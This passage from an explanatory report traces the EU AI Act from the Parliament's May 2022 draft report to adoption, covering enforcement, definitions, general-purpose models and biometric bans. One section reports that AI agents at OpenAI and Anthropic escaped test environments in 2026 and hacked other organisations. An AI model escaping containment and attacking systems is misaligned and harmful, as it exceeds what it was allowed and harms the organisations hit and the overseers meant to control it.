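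The Commission then demands the training data within 15 days. If the company misses a deadline set in a formal decision, it risks a fine of up to €16 million, or 2 percent of its turnover. If the Commission confirms the bias, it can order the company to correct the software and ban its sale if the company refuses. The fine for the bias could reach €48 million, because the Commission's proposal put breaches of the data rules in the top tier of 6 percent.

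The woman in Warsaw would receive none of this money. She would have to sue for compensation under other laws, such as those against discrimination at work. She might also wait a long time for the Commission to finish its case, because the draft set deadlines for the national authority and the Board but not for the Commission.

### Stronger powers for Brussels than for national authorities?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, had asked for many of these changes. In an assessment published six days before the presentation, ICCL (2022) welcomed EU-level enforcement, the right to complain and the power to reverse-engineer AI systems. It mainly criticised the co-rapporteurs for giving the new inspection powers only to the Commission. This criticism was important because national authorities would still have handled most cases.

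The gap may have been smaller than ICCL suggested, because the Commission's proposal applied the EU's general regulation on product checks to AI. That regulation already allowed national authorities to make unannounced inspections and reverse-engineer products. It was less clear whether they could do so remotely, which matters for software that runs on a distant server. The adopted Act allows them to use both powers remotely.

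ICCL also wanted private users to register, and it wanted the database to include incidents and near misses, so that companies could learn from one another's mistakes before anyone came to harm. Airlines have long shared their near misses. But companies might report fewer of them if each report became public.

### What the adopted Act does instead

The Act kept the right to complain, but in a different form. *Article 85*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, shows that any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a national authority. The trade union can therefore complain without showing that the system affected it. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply or a decision.

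Lawmakers justified the lighter approach by saying that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies", according to *Recital 170*, a page from the European Commission's guide to the Act. That is more convincing for the woman in Warsaw, who can rely on discrimination law, than for someone whose only complaint is a breach of the AI Act itself. But unlike the co-rapporteurs' chapter on remedies, the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

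The final Act does not include the three triggers. National authorities enforce most of it, and member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The Commission can join them in investigating high-risk systems that present a serious risk in several countries, but it cannot take over a case just because the harm has spread. National authorities would therefore normally handle the case of the employers' hiring software, once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

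The Commission's own powers mainly concern general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules on them by demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fining it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Union's digital omnibus has widened this role. It put the AI Office in charge of AI systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. If a national authority asks it to act on such a system, the office must say within four months whether it will, and explain any refusal. National authorities still oversee some systems, including those for law enforcement, border management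 and the courts, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary by a civil society project.

The draft report would have assigned cases to the Commission based on how widely the harm spread, while the law now assigns them mostly based on who built the system. The Commission's AI Office can handle a case about a chatbot with few users if the chatbot's maker also built the underlying model. It normally can't handle one about hiring software built on another company's model, even if the software harms applicants in all 27 member states. The current test is easier to apply because an authority can usually find out who built a model before there is evidence of harm, but it excludes many of the cross-border cases that the co-rapporteurs had in mind.

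### The first test of the Commission's powers

The Commission's first major case may concern Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

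On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. The Commission had not opened them by 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January.

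The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covered such cases when the Commission made its inquiries. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

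## What did MEPs debate on 11 May 2022, and how were their disputes settled?

MEPs mostly welcomed the draft report on 11 May 2022, but lawmakers took another 22 months to settle five questions raised that morning. These were the definition of AI, general-purpose AI, the burden on innovation, facial recognition in public places, and whether organisations should assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

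### The session and its record

LIBE's minutes, the European Parliament's *Acta* (2022), show that the meeting opened at 9.05 and that the joint item with IMCO ended at 10.10. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, the chair of LIBE, presided together with Andrus Ansip, a vice-chair of IMCO. Tudorache and Benifei presented their report, and ten MEPs then spoke in this order:

1. Axel Voss (European People's Party, EPP, Germany)
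2. Deirdre Clune (EPP, Ireland)
3. Birgit Sippel (S&D, Germany)
4. Kim van Sparrentak (Greens, Netherlands)
5. Rob Rooken (European Conservatives and Reformists, Netherlands)
6. Pernando Barrena Arza (The Left, Spain)
7. Kateřina Konečná (The Left, Czechia)
8. Ibán García del Blanco (S&D, Spain)
9. Eva Maydell (EPP, Bulgaria)
10. Marcel Kolaja (Greens, Czechia)

That left about five minutes for each of the twelve, not counting the chairs' remarks. Voss and Clune had more influence than most of the others because they were shadow rapporteurs for the centre-right EPP, the Parliament's largest group (European Parliament briefing, 2024). They later negotiated the text with Benifei and Tudorache.

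The minutes do not record what anyone said. The arguments are known mainly from the news service Agence Europe, which reported the views of Tudorache, Benifei, Voss and Clune but not those of the other eight speakers. Its English article is translated from French, and some of the terms are confusing. The "AI Office" systems that can write articles are almost certainly the draft report's "AI authors", and the "predictive checks" that Tudorache wanted to ban are predictive policing. The article is therefore more reliable for the speakers' general positions than for their exact words.

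### How broad should the definition of AI be?

The AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI. Tudorache wanted a broad definition because a narrow one "would leave gaps". Clune wanted to rework some definitions because people in industry and universities had found the interpretation "complicated". Agence Europe did not specify which definitions Clune meant, but the definition of AI is the most likely.

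Most of the breadth of the AI definition came from the Commission's proposal, which covered software built with any technique listed in Annex I, including machine learning, ordinary statistics and systems that apply rules written by experts. In Amendment 55 of their *Draft Report* (2022), Benifei and Tudorache kept the reference to this list, deleted the condition that a system's objectives must be "human-defined", and added "hypotheses" to the examples of what AI can produce.

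A council might decide housing benefit claims with a program that adds up points under rules its staff wrote. Annex I arguably covered that program, so its provider would have had to meet the high-risk requirements. Tudorache had a point, because a claimant can lose their home under an unfair rule whether it came from a person or a machine. But officials wrote unfair rules long before they had computers, and claimants can already challenge those under other laws. It is hard to see why the same rules should need an AI law just because a program applies them.

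Lawmakers eventually dropped the list of techniques. Article 3(1) of the adopted Act defines AI as a machine-based system that can work with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This closely follows the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the council's program is not AI under the Act.

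The Act kept the substance of the co-rapporteurs' deletion of "human-defined", since it covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, but lawyers can still argue about whether a traditional statistical credit score counts as AI.

### General-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by its intended use, which works badly for a system that can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council had proposed that general-purpose AI should not fall under the law merely because a company put it on the market. Tudorache told MEPs that he and Benifei disagreed with such exclusions, but also said that companies making general-purpose AI "need not worry" and would bear no regulatory burden.

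The draft report contained a mechanism that could reconcile these two statements, which seem to contradict each other. Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, noted that none of the amendments dealt with general-purpose AI. The term appears only in the explanatory statement, where the co-rapporteurs opposed any exception for it. But Amendments 132 to 135 would still have affected general-purpose AI. Under them, a company that changed an AI system's purpose in a way that made the system high-risk would have replaced the original maker as its provider.

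For example, if a start-up had turned a general language model into hiring software, it would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, and the model's maker would not. The start-up might have been unable to comply, because it would have had to check training data that only the maker had. The co-rapporteurs did not address this problem. Their Amendment 99 covered the opposite case, in which providers cannot get data that their users hold.

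Tudorache's reassurance also fitted poorly with the high-risk entry for AI that writes articles and novels, because a company selling a language model for that purpose would have had much to worry about.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became harder to argue that only the companies building on such models should have duties. The adopted Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, Articles 51 to 56. Providers must document their models, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models have some exemptions.

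According to the European Parliament briefing, the chapter sets stricter requirements for models with "high-impact capabilities" that could pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Tudorache therefore kept general-purpose AI within the law, but the Act did burden its makers with rules, which the Commission now enforces.

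### The burden on innovation

Voss asked MEPs to weigh the pros and cons "so as not to hinder the development of AI" and to focus more on autonomous systems. He probably wanted fewer duties for simple software that leaves decisions to people, though the Agence Europe article does not explain his remark about autonomous systems. Several other MEPs also warned against burdening innovation, according to the article.

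The co-rapporteurs answered in their explanatory statement that clear rules help companies to innovate. They had also made some concessions to industry. The Commission's proposal required the data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which is practically impossible for a large dataset. Amendment 96 required this only "to the best extent possible", and the adopted Act uses the same phrase.

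The draft report, however, would have made it harder for providers to comply with the rules on bias. Amendment 95 required them to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases, but Amendment 98 deleted a provision that let them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to do so. Benifei and Tudorache argued that the AI Act should not create a separate legal basis for processing personal data. Deleting the provision would have protected privacy, but providers cannot easily find out whether hiring software rejects too many Roma applicants without knowing which applicants are Roma. They would have had to rely on an exception in data protection law, which generally prohibits processing such data. Lawmakers restored the provision in Article 10(5) of the Act, with strict safeguards.

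The adopted Act compromises on how long certificates for high-risk systems can remain valid. An outside body issues a certificate when it approves a system. The Commission proposed a limit of five years, and the co-rapporteurs proposed four. The Act sets the limit at five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers and four years for the uses in Annex III.

The largest concession to Voss's side came in Article 6(3) of the Act. A system used for a purpose in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts job applications by date can therefore avoid the high-risk rules, but one that profiles the applicants cannot. This seems better than a general focus on autonomous systems, because software can do serious harm even when a person formally makes the decision, for example if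 a busy recruiter simply accepts its ranking of applicants.

The dispute continued after the Act became law. The European Commission (2025) proposed changes to it, with stated aims that included competitiveness and lighter regulatory burdens. The resulting law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

### Facial recognition in public places

The co-rapporteurs did not change the Commission's proposed ban on live remote biometric identification by police, which had exceptions for finding victims of crime, preventing attacks and finding suspects. Apart from a change on predictive policing, they amended Article 5 only to confirm that bans in other laws would still apply (Amendment 77). A full ban therefore depended on the amendments that several S&D members had announced.

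Supporters of a full ban could argue that even a narrow exception requires a system that can watch everyone, because finding one missing child means comparing the face of every passer-by with the child's. The argument for exceptions is that few people would want the police to ignore a tool that could find a kidnapped child within the hour.

The supporters of a ban won in the Parliament. Its 2023 position prohibited live biometric identification in public places by anyone, with no exceptions for the police. It allowed the police to search recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval. EPP members tried to restore exceptions for live use when the full Parliament voted in June 2023, but they lost.

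The governments then got most of the exceptions back. Article 5(1)(h) of the adopted Act allows police to use live identification in public places when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
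- finding suspects of listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an urgent case the police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. They can use the exceptions only if national law allows them, so a country can keep a full ban on police use.

This is much closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal than to the Parliament's position. The Parliament did obtain a shorter list of crimes, stronger safeguards and some other biometric bans, including one on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV.

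### Assessing the effects on fundamental rights

Benifei announced that he would ask for an impact assessment that took better account of vulnerable people and groups. In Amendment 309 of the draft report, the co-rapporteurs already asked public bodies to enter in the EU database a summary of the "fundamental rights impact assessment" they had carried out under an obligation "set out in this Regulation". But neither the Commission's proposal nor the other 308 amendments created that obligation. Perhaps the co-rapporteurs had removed an article creating it because they could not agree on it, and forgot to delete the reference.

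The Parliament's 2023 position filled the gap by requiring nearly all users of high-risk systems, public and private, to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 of the adopted Act applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the national authority of the results.

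In the earlier example of the hiring tool, the public hospital in Spain would have to make this assessment once the high-risk rules apply, but the private employer in Warsaw would not, even though rejected applicants face the same risk in both places. The argument for exempting the employer is that small companies could seldom do the assessment well and that the provider must already manage the risks. But a provider in Austria knows little about who applies for jobs in Warsaw, so the assessment would have been most useful for this kind of system.

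### From 3,000 amendments to the final vote

At the end of the session, the chairs announced that MEPs could table amendments until noon on 1 June. This was two weeks later than planned, and Table.Media reported that the delay threatened the co-rapporteurs' ambitious timetable. IEU Monitoring (2022), a news service on EU affairs, had reported that the committees would vote in late September, although others expected the vote in November.

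MEPs submitted more than 3,000 amendments, Table.Media reported on 1 July. The committees discussed them on 30 June in a 59-minute meeting, according to the European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022). Ansip announced there that the next meeting should take place at the end of September. It took place on 26 October, when MEPs spent 46 minutes on compromise amendments, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022). Compromise amendments merge competing amendments into one text that several groups can support. The groups did most of this work outside the meetings, in what Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* called "long months of internal negotiations".

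The committees adopted their report by a large majority on 11 May 2023, exactly a year after the presentation. The full Parliament debated it on 13 June (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle*, 2023) and approved it the next day as its negotiating position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions.

Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a deal after 36 hours of talks between 6 and 8 December 2023. The two committees approved it in February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council did so on 21 May. The EU published the AI Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.
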